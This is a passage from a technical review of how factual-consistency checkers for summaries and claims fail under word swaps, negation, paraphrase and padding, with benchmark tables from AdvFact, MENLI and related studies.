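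To find out whether models had learned the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues created a test set called HANS by filling sentence templates with words. The overlap shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The four models they tested, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10 percent on the second, where guessing would score 50 percent. BERT got 0 percent on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", which have the same structure as the false claim about Peter Long. Other research had found that BERT could tell a sentence's subject from its object, so McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the training data.

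The negation shortcut comes from how people wrote the data. For MNLI, online workers read a sentence and wrote one that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. An easy way to write a contradiction is to add "not", so the word became a cue for the contradiction label. Researchers call such a by-product an annotation artefact.

An inserted "not" therefore triggers both shortcuts. The high overlap pushes the model towards "entailment", and the negation pushes it towards "contradiction". If the negation has the stronger effect, the checker correctly rejects the edited claim, but for a bad reason, and it may also reject faithful claims that contain a negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) includes examples that could expose this flaw. Inserting "not" into a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich makes it false, while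 adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen makes it true. A checker that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood would get only the Bayern Munich claim right.

The overlap cue still exists in new NLI data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested how often a program could guess the answer from word overlap alone. The program got 57 percent right before filtering and 54 percent after, where chance is about 33 percent. Its accuracy fell to 40 percent only on a specially selected hard subset. These numbers describe the data and not any particular model, but a model trained on such data can still use the shortcut to improve its accuracy.

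### Six checkers on AdvFact

Chen and colleagues' AdvFact is the most systematic test of single-word edits on consistency checkers, although all six of its checkers are now old. Besides FactCC, they are:

- three NLI models trained on MNLI, built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA;
- DAE, which splits a claim into pairs of grammatically linked words and judges each pair;
- FEQA, a question-answering checker.

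One of AdvFact's six sets of claims consists of the 503 claims from Kryściński and colleagues' own test of FactCC. The table below shows accuracy, in percent, on those claims and their edited versions. The last row shows what a program would score if it accepted every claim, calculated from the number of true and false claims in each set.

| Checker | Original claims | Antonyms | Numbers | Names | Details deleted |
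|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 86.1 | 13.0 | 55.2 | 86.6 | 75.1 |
| DAE | 71.8 | 24.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 69.0 |
| FEQA | 77.9 | 29.4 | 42.3 | 50.2 | 69.7 |
| MNLI-BERT | 79.9 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 36.1 | 88.2 |
| MNLI-RoBERTa | 83.3 | 17.2 | 31.0 | 34.8 | 91.8 |
| MNLI-ELECTRA | 68.8 | 46.1 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 69.4 |
| Accepting everything | 87.7 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 100.0 |

FactCC's results reflect its artificial training data. That data included swapped names, and FactCC scored between 81 and 87 percent on the name edits in all six sets. It contained no antonyms, and FactCC missed most of the antonym edits. The number results are harder to explain, because FactCC had trained on swapped numbers too. But Chen and colleagues' number edits go beyond swaps. Some put "more than" or "after" in front of an unchanged figure, and the true versions can require arithmetic with dates. FactCC had apparently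 learned to recognize the particular edits in its training data rather than to compare quantities in general.

The fall from 86.1 to 13.0 percent overstates the effect of the antonyms. Of the 503 original claims, 441 are true, so a checker can score well by accepting nearly everything, and none of the six checkers scored higher than this strategy would. The antonym set has only false claims, so accuracy on it is the share of claims that the checker rejects.

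A fairer comparison uses only the false claims in both sets. Kryściński and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 74 percent for FactCC on the same 503 claims. If t is the share of true claims that FactCC accepts and f is the share of false claims that it rejects, then

(t + f)/2 = 0.74 and (441t + 62f)/503 = 0.861

These give t ≈ 0.90 and f ≈ 0.58, so FactCC rejected about 58 percent of the false claims that summarizers wrote and 13 percent of those that the antonym rule made. That drop is still large, but much smaller than the one from 86 to 13.

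### Why FactCC's accuracy rose on edited reference summaries

On human-written reference summaries, FactCC's accuracy rose from 40.6 to 63.2 percent after the antonym edits. Chen and colleagues explain that the original summaries are so heavily paraphrased that FactCC wrongly rejects many of them. All the original claims in this set count as true and all the antonym versions as false, so rejecting a claim is wrong before the edit but correct after it.

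Replacing accuracy with the share of claims each checker accepts removes the effect. The next table gives this share for the reference summaries and for sentences copied from the source. An ideal checker would accept every original and reject every edited version except the roughly 10 percent of antonym edits that don't make the claim false.

| Checker | Copied sentences: original | With antonym | Reference summaries: original | With antonym |
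|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 72.5 | 65.1 | 40.6 | 36.8 |
| DAE | 67.0 | 65.2 | 77.7 | 74.6 |
| FEQA | 81.0 | 72.2 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| MNLI-BERT | 76.5 | 71.5 | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| MNLI-RoBERTa | 92.9 | 87.6 | 52.1 | 47.8 |
| MNLI-ELECTRA | 79.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 66.8 |

FactCC accepted about 41 percent of the faithful summaries and 37 percent of those falsified with antonyms, so the edits hardly affected its verdicts. Antonyms also had little effect on nearly every other checker in the table. They lowered the acceptance rate by 2 to 9 percentage points on copied sentences and by 3 to 17 points on reference summaries. The comparison isn't exact, since a sentence with several replaceable words produces several edited claims, but this can't explain why the acceptance rates changed so little.

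The table also shows two weaknesses that accuracy figures mix together. In both, the checker responds little to the word that determines the right answer, so it gives mostly the same verdict to true and false claims. MNLI-RoBERTa accepts most copied sentences, as the overlap shortcut predicts, while FactCC and FEQA reject most reference summaries because the wording is unfamiliar.

### Deleting details

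AdvFact's deletions, which Chen and colleagues call syntactic pruning, should leave a true claim true, so they test whether a checker wrongly rejects true claims. Naturally occurring mistakes prompted these deletions, including FactCC's rejection of a true claim about AC/DC drummer Phil Rudd's guilty plea.

Many of the accuracy changes after pruning again come from a change in the mix of true and false claims. FEQA's accuracy on one set of XSum summaries fell from 91.6 to 4.2 percent. But 92 percent of the original summaries are unfaithful and all the pruned ones are faithful, so a program that rejected every summary would fall from 92 percent to zero.

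The copied sentences and reference summaries avoid this problem because both the originals and the pruned versions count as true. On copied sentences, pruning lowered FactCC's acceptance rate from 72.5 to 68.2 percent and FEQA's from 81.0 to 72.1 percent. The rates for DAE and the three MNLI models rose slightly. On reference summaries, no checker's rate changed by more than 4 points. Leaving out details causes some false rejections by FactCC and FEQA, but it is a much smaller problem than antonyms.

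Numerical inference made up only 1.3 percent of the causes that Chen and colleagues identified in FactCC's 140 natural mistakes. Replaced verbs, adjectives and nouns made up 12.4 percent, and trouble with different forms of the same name made up 17 percent. The large effect of the number edits shows that FactCC handled them badly, but such errors were rare in those summaries. The same weakness would probably matter more in financial or medical text, where numbers are more frequent.

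### Misspelt names and missing commas

AlignScore was trained on far more varied data than FactCC, but small edits can still cause errors. In the two cases from Wang and colleagues described earlier, the false claim about "Mari Louze" scores 0.965 and the true claim that lacks the comma in "2,000 ft" scores 0.02, so no pass mark would classify both correctly.

The comma probably matters because of how the model splits text into tokens. AlignScore's language model, RoBERTa, breaks "2,000" into several tokens but treats "2000" as one. The two forms therefore have little in common as input, and the model can only learn in training that they mean the same. With the misspelt name, most of the claim still matches the source exactly, and the model has probably learned to tolerate small spelling differences.

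Wang and colleagues also tested the two weaknesses on larger sets. They had a language model, Mistral-7B, produce false claims by changing one or two letters of a name ("Dee Smith" became "Dee Smyth"). It also rewrote numbers, changing "100" to "101" to make false claims and to "one hundred" to make true ones. AlignScore's ROC AUC was 64.3 percent on names and 86.4 percent on numbers. The example with the comma therefore seems to be unusually bad, while the one with the name reflects a general weakness.

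This weakness may not extend to ordinary name swaps. "Dee Smyth" differs from "Dee Smith" by one letter, but a summarizer that confuses two people in an article usually puts in a completely different name. Training the checker on cleaner data didn't help with the misspellings, and that version scored 64.0 percent. Adding altered names to the training data raised the score to 84.8 percent.

### What newer checkers catch

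NLI models trained mainly on general sentence pairs still have trouble with single-word edits. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o insert small errors into 646 answers to medical questions. One edit changes a finding about patients "with" head injuries to patients "without" them, and another replaces the protein TNF-α with IL-6. They gave each checker an answer and the passage that shows whether it is true. A DeBERTa model trained on MNLI, newer and stronger than BERT, scored an F1 of 56.6 percent, averaged over true and false answers, where guessing would score about 50. A small general-purpose language model, Qwen3-4B, scored 71.1, and GPT-4o scored 91.3.

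The medical vocabulary may explain part of the NLI model's low score. Some of the items were also unsuitable for the model, because it had to find a contradiction to reject an answer. In a sample of 120 pairs, annotators confirmed an error in only 86 percent, and most of the rest added plausible details that the passage neither stated nor contradicted. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a score so close to chance.

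Checkers that train on planted errors do much better, as long as the test errors resemble the training errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to find discrepancies between different language versions of manuals for farm equipment. It then tested the checker on changes to numbers that differed from those in the training data:

| Change to the number | Share caught |
|---|---|
| One digit changed | 93–99% |
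| Ten times larger | 86–95% |
| Ten times smaller | 4–55% |

A possible explanation is that making a number ten times smaller often just removes a zero. When 120 becomes 12, no new digit appears, so the checker has to detect a missing one. An average over all number edits would have hidden this gap, which is serious because a manual that gives a tenth of the correct pressure or dose could be dangerous. The checker also raised false alarms on 13 percent of edits that preserved the meaning. Despite its high detection rates, its alerts on real translations were unreliable, at least in Finnish.

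*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models on 717 claims from Spanish fact-checking data that had been true until their numbers were changed. A fine-tuned model identified about 97 percent of them as false. The untuned model gave a usable answer for only 175 of the claims. It was correct on 74 percent of those, or 18 percent of all 717.

The 97 percent needs the same caution as AdvFact's antonym results, because all 717 edited claims are false. The Spanish test data also contains 15,059 claims that were false both before and after the edit. A model biased towards answering "false" would do well on nearly all of this data, so the result is convincing only if the model is also accurate on claims that stayed true.

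In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on several types of artificial error and asked them to find each error and name its type. The Llama-based model correctly identified 90 percent of the entity errors, 95 percent of the predicate errors and 89 percent of the faithful claims. GPT-5, without this training, scored 57, 64 and 41 percent. Finding an error but naming the wrong type counted as a failure, so the figures understate how many errors GPT-5 noticed. The percentages also imply that there were only about 21 entity errors, so the Llama-based model got two of them wrong.

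The better of the two trained models lost nearly all of its advantage over GPT-5 on errors from real summarizers. On FRANK, a benchmark of human-annotated summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 77.2 percent, compared with 76.5 for GPT-5. Bai and colleagues had created their training data and their main test set with the same procedure, so the large gap on that test set may mostly reflect training on the same kind of errors. The human labels in FRANK are also imperfect, which limits how far one checker can outscore another. Even so, the comparison suggests that success at catching planted names and numbers poorly predicts performance on natural errors.

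Recent tests disagree about which edits are hardest. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each of 239 correct answers about meeting transcripts and ran a checker called MARC on them. In MedFabric, Kwok and colleagues sorted the results of a checker based on a language model by type of edit:

| Type of edit | MARC, meeting answers | Language-model checker, medical answers |
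|---|---|---|
| Wrong person, name or term | 97.9% | 66.2% |
| Changed number | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Reversed claim or negation | 94.8% | 58.8% |

Detection rates for changed numbers are almost the same in the meeting and medical answers, but changed names and negations were easy to detect in the meeting answers and hard to detect in the medical ones. The choice of items probably explains much of this difference. Kwok and colleagues kept only errors that had fooled GPT-4o when it compared the false answer with the true one, so their rates are lower than they would be for typical errors. They attribute the difficulty of detecting negations to how one small word reverses the claim and leaves the rest intact. That is plausible, but at most about 70 of their items are negations, too few to show whether negations are harder to detect than swapped names. Negations may also have been easier to detect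 in the meeting answers because reversing those claims changed more of the wording than replacing "with" by "without".

Kwok and colleagues also found some evidence that newer checkers don't rely on the overlap shortcut. Whether their language-model checker caught a false answer was unrelated to the answer's word overlap with the passage (correlation 0.02). The number of changed words made no difference either. These results fit the large gap between GPT-4o and the MNLI-trained model, and suggest that the shortcut is mainly a problem for checkers that learned it from NLI data.

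Some developers have responded by checking names and numbers separately. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, extract all the quantities from a summary and look for each one in the source. Their program treats "2,500", "2500" and "2.5K" as equal, which avoids AlignScore's error with the comma. To allow for rounding, it also accepts a number within 5 percent of one in the source. It uses the surrounding words only to choose between several matches.

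Taken literally, these rules accept many false numbers. If the library story also mentioned that the town's annual budget is $21 million, the claim that the library will cost $21 million would count as an exact match. A cost of $12.5 million would pass as a rounded version of $12 million. The year 2011 is within half a percent of 2002, so the tolerance would have to exclude dates.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that has a similar problem with names. One part of the score checks whether a name in the answer appears in the evidence, and gives full marks for an exact match. "Peter Long" would get full marks in the claim that he backed the library, because the source sentence mentions him. Other parts of the score compare meanings and numbers, so the claim wouldn't necessarily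 pass. But looking up names and numbers works best against invented ones, and AdvFact mostly swaps in names and numbers already in the source.

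## Contradictions in new words and faithful text that is marked down

Single-word edits leave most of the source's wording in place. Summarizers often reword the source throughout, and then a checker that relies on shared words can go wrong in the opposite direction. Here are four versions of one claim from the library story:

| | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the source's wording | The town council approved a new library | The town council rejected a new library |
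| In new words | Local politicians gave the go-ahead for somewhere to borrow books | Local politicians threw out the idea of somewhere to borrow books |

Both reworded claims share only the word "the" with the source sentence. A checker that only counted shared words would accept the top row and reject the bottom row. It would reject the reworded contradiction correctly, but only by luck, and the faithful paraphrase wrongly. A checker that compared topics might accept all four claims, since all are about a council's decision on a library. A test of reworded contradictions therefore also needs true claims that are reworded just as heavily.

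### Copied and reworded news summaries

Godbole and Jia found that all five of their checkers rejected supported claims more often when the claims shared few two-word sequences with the source. Their error rates on two news datasets give an idea of the size of the effect. CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to copy phrases from the article, while XSum summaries reword it in one sentence. The figures are percentages:

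| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: false acceptance | CNN/DailyMail: false rejection | XSum: false acceptance | XSum: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 71.2 | 2.2 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 69.5 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 59.3 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| AlignScore | 93.2 | 1.5 | 44.9 | 25.1 |

The checkers accepted nearly all the summaries that mostly copy the source text, including most of the unfaithful ones. They also rejected about a quarter of the faithful summaries that reworded it.

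The datasets differ in more than wording. The benchmark treats a whole CNN/DailyMail summary, about three sentences, as one claim, so true sentences often surround the false one. Going by the percentages, only about 59 CNN/DailyMail summaries were unfaithful. All four checkers also had a higher balanced accuracy on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail (75.5 versus 63.3 percent for GPT-4-turbo), so they clearly do more than reject whatever is reworded.

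### A true rewording against a false near-copy

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, designed a test in which overlap always points the wrong way. A scoring method compares two texts with the same anchor text. One is true but reworded, and the other is nearly a copy but contains an error. If m is the method's score, it should satisfy

m(anchor, reworded true text) > m(anchor, near-copy with an error)

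In one version of the test, the anchor is a human-written summary. Chen and Eger made the true text by machine-translating that summary into German and back, and the false text by inserting an error into it. In the other version, the anchor is the source article, which makes the test closer to consistency checking. Each article comes from CNN/DailyMail and has 11 human-written summaries. Chen and Eger inserted an error into the summary worded most like the article and used the other ten as the true texts.

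They used twelve types of error. Nine affect the content:

- adding a noun ("dogs" becomes "dogs and cats");
- dropping between 1 and 20 percent of the words;
- replacing a noun, a verb or an adjective with a random word of the same class (three types);
- adding or removing a negation;
- changing the numbers, the pronouns or a name (three types).

The other three are shuffled word order, a spelling mistake and a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. A typing error doesn't make a summary unfaithful, so the results below cover only the nine content errors. Each result is the percentage of cases in which a method preferred the true text, and guessing would score 50.

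| Method | What the score depends on | Anchor is a human summary | Anchor is the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Shared words | 11.7 | – |
| BERTScore | Similarity between individual words in context | 57.4 | – |
| SUPERT | Similarity to important sentences in the article | – | 27.3 |
| BARTScore | How probable one text is, given the other | 79.2 | 38.9 |
| NLI model based on DeBERTa | Entailment and contradiction | 84.3 | 62.9 |
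| NLI model based on RoBERTa | Entailment and contradiction | 90.5 | 72.2 |

Similarity methods do badly because they add up many small matches. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Suppose an edit replaces one name in a 12-word sentence. The other 11 words still match perfectly, and the new name might have a similarity of 0.4 with the old one, so the average is (11 + 0.4)/12 = 0.95. A paraphrase that changes every word a little, to a similarity of 0.9, averages only 0.90. The false sentence therefore scores higher than the paraphrase, and the gap grows with sentence length.

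An NLI model doesn't have to average in this way and can learn to base its result on a single mismatch. In one of Chen and Eger's examples, the organization Freedom House downgraded Mali to "not free" in 2012. The false version replaces "Mali" with "Melissa", and the true version uses the wording "classified Mali as unfree". BLEURT, a method trained on human ratings, scored the false version higher (0.834 versus 0.787). The RoBERTa-based NLI model gave the false version 0.030 and the true one 0.983.

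The HANS test showed that NLI models also use word overlap as a shortcut, but this did less damage here. The RoBERTa-based model had also trained on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. This may explain why it beat the DeBERTa-based model, which had trained only on MNLI.

Random replacements like "Melissa" are easy to spot, and Chen and Eger expect swaps between similar names to be harder to detect. Their scoring formula is a more serious limitation. They tried several ways to turn the NLI probabilities into a score, and the best one for comparing a summary with its article was minus the probability of contradiction. This formula would not penalize an invented detail that contradicts nothing in the article. A consistency checker has to reject such details, so the 72.2 percent reflects how well the method detects contradictions more than how well it checks support.

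Splitting texts into sentences made the result worse. SummaC, using the same RoBERTa-based NLI model, ranked the true summary higher in 53 percent of all comparisons, compared with 72 percent when the NLI model was applied to whole texts. Often no single source sentence entails a whole human-written summary sentence, while a near-copy with one error may closely resemble a source sentence. The two methods also use the NLI probabilities differently, which could account for part of the gap.

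BARTScore achieved 91.9 percent on BUMP's minimal pairs but only 38.9 percent in the MENLI test. The two summaries in a minimal pair have nearly the same wording, while those in the MENLI test are worded quite differently, and this difference affects BARTScore more than the error does. Candidate summaries of one article will also usually differ in wording throughout, so a high pair-ranking rate on minimal pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice of the most faithful one.

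BARTScore did much better, at 79.6 percent, on an older set of summary pairs with natural errors, where the true summary was not deliberately given less overlap than the false one. The NLI models scored 86.6 and 88.5 percent on those pairs. A similarity method would therefore fail less often in ordinary use than on the MENLI test, which was designed to be hard. When Chen and Eger put both a number error and a negation into the same sentence in their translation data, accuracy rose by an average of 28 points, because the false text was no longer such a close copy.

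### What surface features can predict

MENLI shows that wording can mislead a scoring method. Ramprasad and Wallace asked how much of a checker's success on ordinary benchmarks could come from wording alone. They trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from six features:

- the overlap in two-word sequences between summary and source;
- the share of the summary's names and other entities that occur in the source;
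- the average similarity between each summary sentence and the closest source sentence;
- the share of the summary's words that are new;
- the share of its sentences that are new;
- the length of the source divided by the length of the summary.

None of these features can show who did what to whom. Even so, on datasets it had not trained on, the network did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC and UniEval at judging summaries of documents. (UniEval is a language model that scores a text by answering a yes-or-no question about it.) On summaries of dialogues, it beat all three. AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4 prompt called ChatGPT-DA did better than the network.

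In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the study, Ramprasad and Wallace used the network to sort the test items into easy ones, which can be judged correctly from surface features alone, and hard ones, which can't. Every checker did substantially worse on the hard items. A checker's average score on a benchmark therefore depends partly on the share of easy items, and it could fall on new data simply because the mix is different.

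Mislabelled items probably make the hard group look harder than it is. If a faithful summary with high overlap is wrongly labelled "unfaithful", the network will predict "faithful", and the mismatch will put the item in the hard group. A good checker will then be marked wrong for a correct answer. Seo and colleagues found wrong labels in at least 6.7 percent of the examples they studied. In a benchmark with that error rate, if a fifth of the items were hard and all the wrong labels fell among them, a third of the hard items would be mislabelled. That is an extreme case, but some of the drop must come from mislabelling.

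Matching a checker's accuracy also doesn't prove that the checker uses the same features. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore trained the network to predict each checker's scores instead of the human labels. Its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the checkers' scores, and least strongly with those of UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. They treat this as only a hint, since an accurate checker's scores would also correlate with any feature that goes along with faithfulness, so finding out what a checker responds to requires changing the text.

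### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that human annotators had marked as inconsistent, each paired with a version that people had corrected with minimal edits. A GPT-4 model also rewrote each faulty summary in several ways that should preserve its errors, such as paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shuffling its sentences or substituting synonyms. A good checker should score the corrected version higher than the faulty summary and the rewrites about the same as it.

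SummaC and UniEval failed this test most clearly. Their scores rose only slightly after corrections and moved more after harmless rewrites. QuestEval's average score didn't change at all when people corrected the errors. AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA responded most strongly to corrections, though AlignScore and MiniCheck also reacted to a range of rewrites. ChatGPT-DA was the steadiest, apart from its reaction to added negations. (This leaves aside the rewrite that added a source sentence, which is a form of padding.)

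The comparison is a little unfair to checkers that average over sentences. If one sentence in a five-sentence summary is wrong, correcting it can raise the average by at most 0.2, while a paraphrase changes all five sentences and can shift every sentence's score. But summaries from two different systems also differ in wording everywhere and in accuracy in perhaps one place, so a checker with SummaC's or UniEval's sensitivities could easily rank them by style.

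The six surface features predicted UniEval's scores relatively poorly, yet UniEval reacted strongly to changes that don't affect accuracy. It must be responding to something superficial that the features don't capture. Negation is an obvious candidate, because none of the six measures it.

### Seven rewrites of long summaries

Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewriting experiment on summaries of much longer texts. Their sources were science-fiction stories (about 5,200 tokens on average), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (14,400 tokens) and sets of computer science papers (16,300 tokens). GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways, and six checkers scored the original and the rewritten versions against passages retrieved from the source.

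The legal summaries produced the largest changes. The table gives each checker's average score for the originals and how much it changed after each rewrite:

| Checker | Original | Synonyms | Shorter | Simpler | Paraphrase | Less varied words | Negations | Added source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
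| AlignScore | 0.52 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| SummaC, maximum | 0.38 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 | +0.07 |

Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval barely changed except on the negations. When GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, AlignScore's score fell by more than a quarter, and the score from the version of SummaC with a trained layer fell by more than a third. Synonyms alone cut BARTScore's score by over half, probably because a synonym is often less probable than the word in the source.

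Plain paraphrase had little effect on the other two kinds of summary. AlignScore fell by 0.01 on the scientific summaries and 0.02 on the science-fiction ones, and MiniCheck didn't change on either. But AlignScore's scores for the original summaries were only 0.21 and 0.18, even though those summaries were faithful. That left little room to fall, so the small drops don't show that AlignScore handles paraphrase well. Legal language could still be unusually sensitive to rewording, since many legal terms have no exact synonym.

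Averages also hide some changes in individual scores. If a paraphrase raises one summary's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the average change is zero, but both verdicts may have changed. MiniCheck's average changes of 0.01 are therefore good evidence that it has no general bias against paraphrase, but weaker evidence that its verdict on a given summary would stay the same after paraphrasing.

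### Negations that cancel out

MiniCheck and UniEval reacted strongly to negation in all three kinds of summary:

| Source | MiniCheck: original | MiniCheck: with negations | UniEval: original | UniEval: with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Science-fiction stories | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Ramprasad and Wallace saw the same pattern on shorter texts, where MiniCheck, UniEval and ChatGPT-DA all gave lower scores after the model added negations. In the original summary from their example, an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. In the rewrite, the author did not realize that the test was not on the day they thought. The two sentences mean the same thing, but the second is harder to understand, even for a person.

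Two different mistakes could lower the score of such a sentence. A checker might treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, the shortcut that NLI models learned from their training data. Or it might overlook the "not". If a summary has "not inexpensive" where the source has "expensive", the checker would then compare "inexpensive" with "expensive" and find a contradiction. We can't tell from the average scores which explanation is right.

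It is also possible that the checkers were right. The validation had flagged 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences as contradictions. If those sentences really had become false, and MiniCheck gave each of them zero and left the other scores unchanged, its average on the legal summaries would have fallen from 0.84 to between 0.27 and 0.39. The actual average was 0.40, so MiniCheck could have handled every negation correctly and still produced nearly this result.

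That probably overrates MiniCheck. The NLI model used for validation may also handle negation badly, in which case fewer sentences had really become false. But the rewriting GPT-4o had to do was difficult, because many sentences in a court summary have no natural equivalent with a negation in it. "The court heard the case in 2011" can become "the court did not fail to hear the case in 2011", but a model told to add negations throughout could easily produce something false instead.

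Tests in which the equivalence isn't in doubt suggest that negation does cause errors. *NegT2IBench* (2026) asks models whether an image meets a requirement, stated once in affirmative and once in negated form. A judge that understands both should reverse its answer every time. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 77.5 percent of the requirements, and an older 7-billion-parameter one for only 40.7 percent. Six judges lost between 7.8 and 18.8 points of agreement when the requirements were negated. The two largest lost 7.8 and 16.9 points, so greater size didn't reliably prevent the drop. The smaller Qwen model mostly repeated its affirmative answer, which means it was overlooking the negation.

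*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) points to a different fault in text-only models. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and three others chose the right answer to 89 to 97 percent of affirmative prompts but only 53 to 64 percent of negated ones. They still scored above 97 percent on a separate measure of whether negation affected their answers at all, so they detected the negation but often failed to work out what followed from it. Neither study tested MiniCheck or UniEval, so the two studies make a genuine weakness more plausible but don't show how much of the drop it explains.

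Like "not", the phrase "even though" can make a faithful claim look false. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes an NLI model that misread sentences containing it. In one example, Jesse helps Skylar even though Jesse has homework to do. The model gave a high probability of contradiction, as if helping Skylar meant Jesse had no homework. It also gave high entailment scores to garbled statements that shared words with the text, although human readers had marked those statements as wrong.

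### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

The doubt about negation applies in principle to every rewrite by a language model. Mujahid and colleagues did not have people check their rewrites. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked theirs and believe errors are rare, but don't give an error rate.

The objection can explain only part of the results for ordinary paraphrase. Apart from negation, no rewrite made more than 5.2 percent of the sentences seem to contradict the original. Even if all of those sentences had gone from a perfect score to zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.05, but AlignScore fell by 0.14 on the paraphrased legal summaries. The validation looked only for contradictions, so it could have missed sentences that lost their support without contradicting the original. But at least 14 percent of the sentences would have had to lose their support completely to explain the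 whole drop, and MiniCheck and UniEval scored the same paraphrases slightly higher than the originals. AlignScore was more likely reacting to the wording.

The bias against rewording also appears where no language model wrote the paraphrases. FactCC accepted only 41 percent of the human-written reference summaries in AdvFact, and the article-based version of the MENLI test uses human-written summaries as its true texts. Godbole and Jia found the bias in claims that came mostly from real systems and had human labels.

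Machine paraphrases do sometimes change the meaning, though. In one of Chen and Eger's printed examples, the original sentence is about how much it matters to Mexicans who serves as US president. Translation into German and back turned it into a different claim, that anyone who serves as president is crucial to Mexicans. Their RoBERTa-based NLI model gave this paraphrase a score of 0.974, which the test counted as a success. So an imperfect paraphrase can make a checker look better than it is, as well as worse.

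How much drift a test contains depends on who checks the rewrites and how strictly:

- *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) uses only paraphrases that people have checked by hand. It measures the probability that a model gives the same answer to two wordings of the same problem. This is the safest design, and the most expensive.
- *When Claims Evolve* (2025) has one language model edit claims and another filter the results. Three annotators then unanimously confirmed every edit in their sample that the filter had passed. But they only had to agree that the claim's main point was the same and that the same fact-check still applied to it, so a small change to a figure might have passed.
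- *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) has a much stricter rule. Annotators had to reject a rewrite that turned "20% better" into "20.0001% better", because evidence showing exactly 20 percent could refute it.

The strict rule is better for consistency checking because a checker should catch errors like a wrong digit. Filtering with a model under that rule and having people confirm the results would probably remove most of the doubt about the seven rewrites with a reasonable amount of work.

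### Few recent tests of reworded contradictions

Most of this evidence concerns true text that has been reworded. Few direct tests from 2025 and 2026 examine contradicted claims that have been reworded so that they no longer resemble the source. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes several methods that generate or reword claims, but they mostly date from 2019 to 2021 and use FEVER, a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia. One method replaces nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, then paraphrases the result by machine translation.

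The closest recent test is *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, which uses a language model to rewrite scientific claims and counts how often a checker's verdict changes. It reports this rate separately for supported and refuted claims, which shows whether rewording helps false claims pass. However, the evidence consists of figures and tables, and reading a chart is a different problem from comparing two texts.

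Some of its rewriting instructions could also change the right answer. One is to soften strong claims by using a more cautious tone. Suppose a table shows that a method won on eight of ten datasets. Softening the false claim that it always wins to say that it tends to win makes the claim true, so a checker would be correct to change its verdict. The human check for meaning is therefore especially important for refuted claims.

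Godbole and Jia found that checkers caught more natural errors when the unsupported claims had little overlap with the source, which suggests that contradictions in new words are easier to catch than ones that nearly copy the source. But their low-overlap group mixes contradictions with invented details, and a checker can reject an invented detail because nothing in the source resembles it. To reject a contradiction such as the claim that local politicians threw out the idea of somewhere to borrow books, a checker has to recognize the council and the library in their new words and then notice that the source reports the opposite decision.

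## Padding and reordering: how sentence-by-sentence scoring is exploited

The edits described so far produce a wrong verdict on a single claim. A checker can also classify every claim correctly and still give a bad text a good score because of how it combines the verdicts.

The library summary with the wrong cost scored 0.625, the average of 0.95 for its true claim and 0.30 for the false one. Suppose someone copies two more sentences from the story into the summary: "Builders start work in March" and "Mayor Ruth Adams backed the plan, and councillor Peter Long opposed it." Both match the source word for word, so the checker might give each of them 0.98. The average is now

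(0.95 + 0.30 + 0.98 + 0.98)/4 ≈ 0.80

The summary failed at a pass mark of 0.7 and now passes easily, although the cost is still wrong.

More generally, if a text has m claims with an average score of s, adding k sentences that each score p gives

new score = (m·s + k·p)/(m + k)

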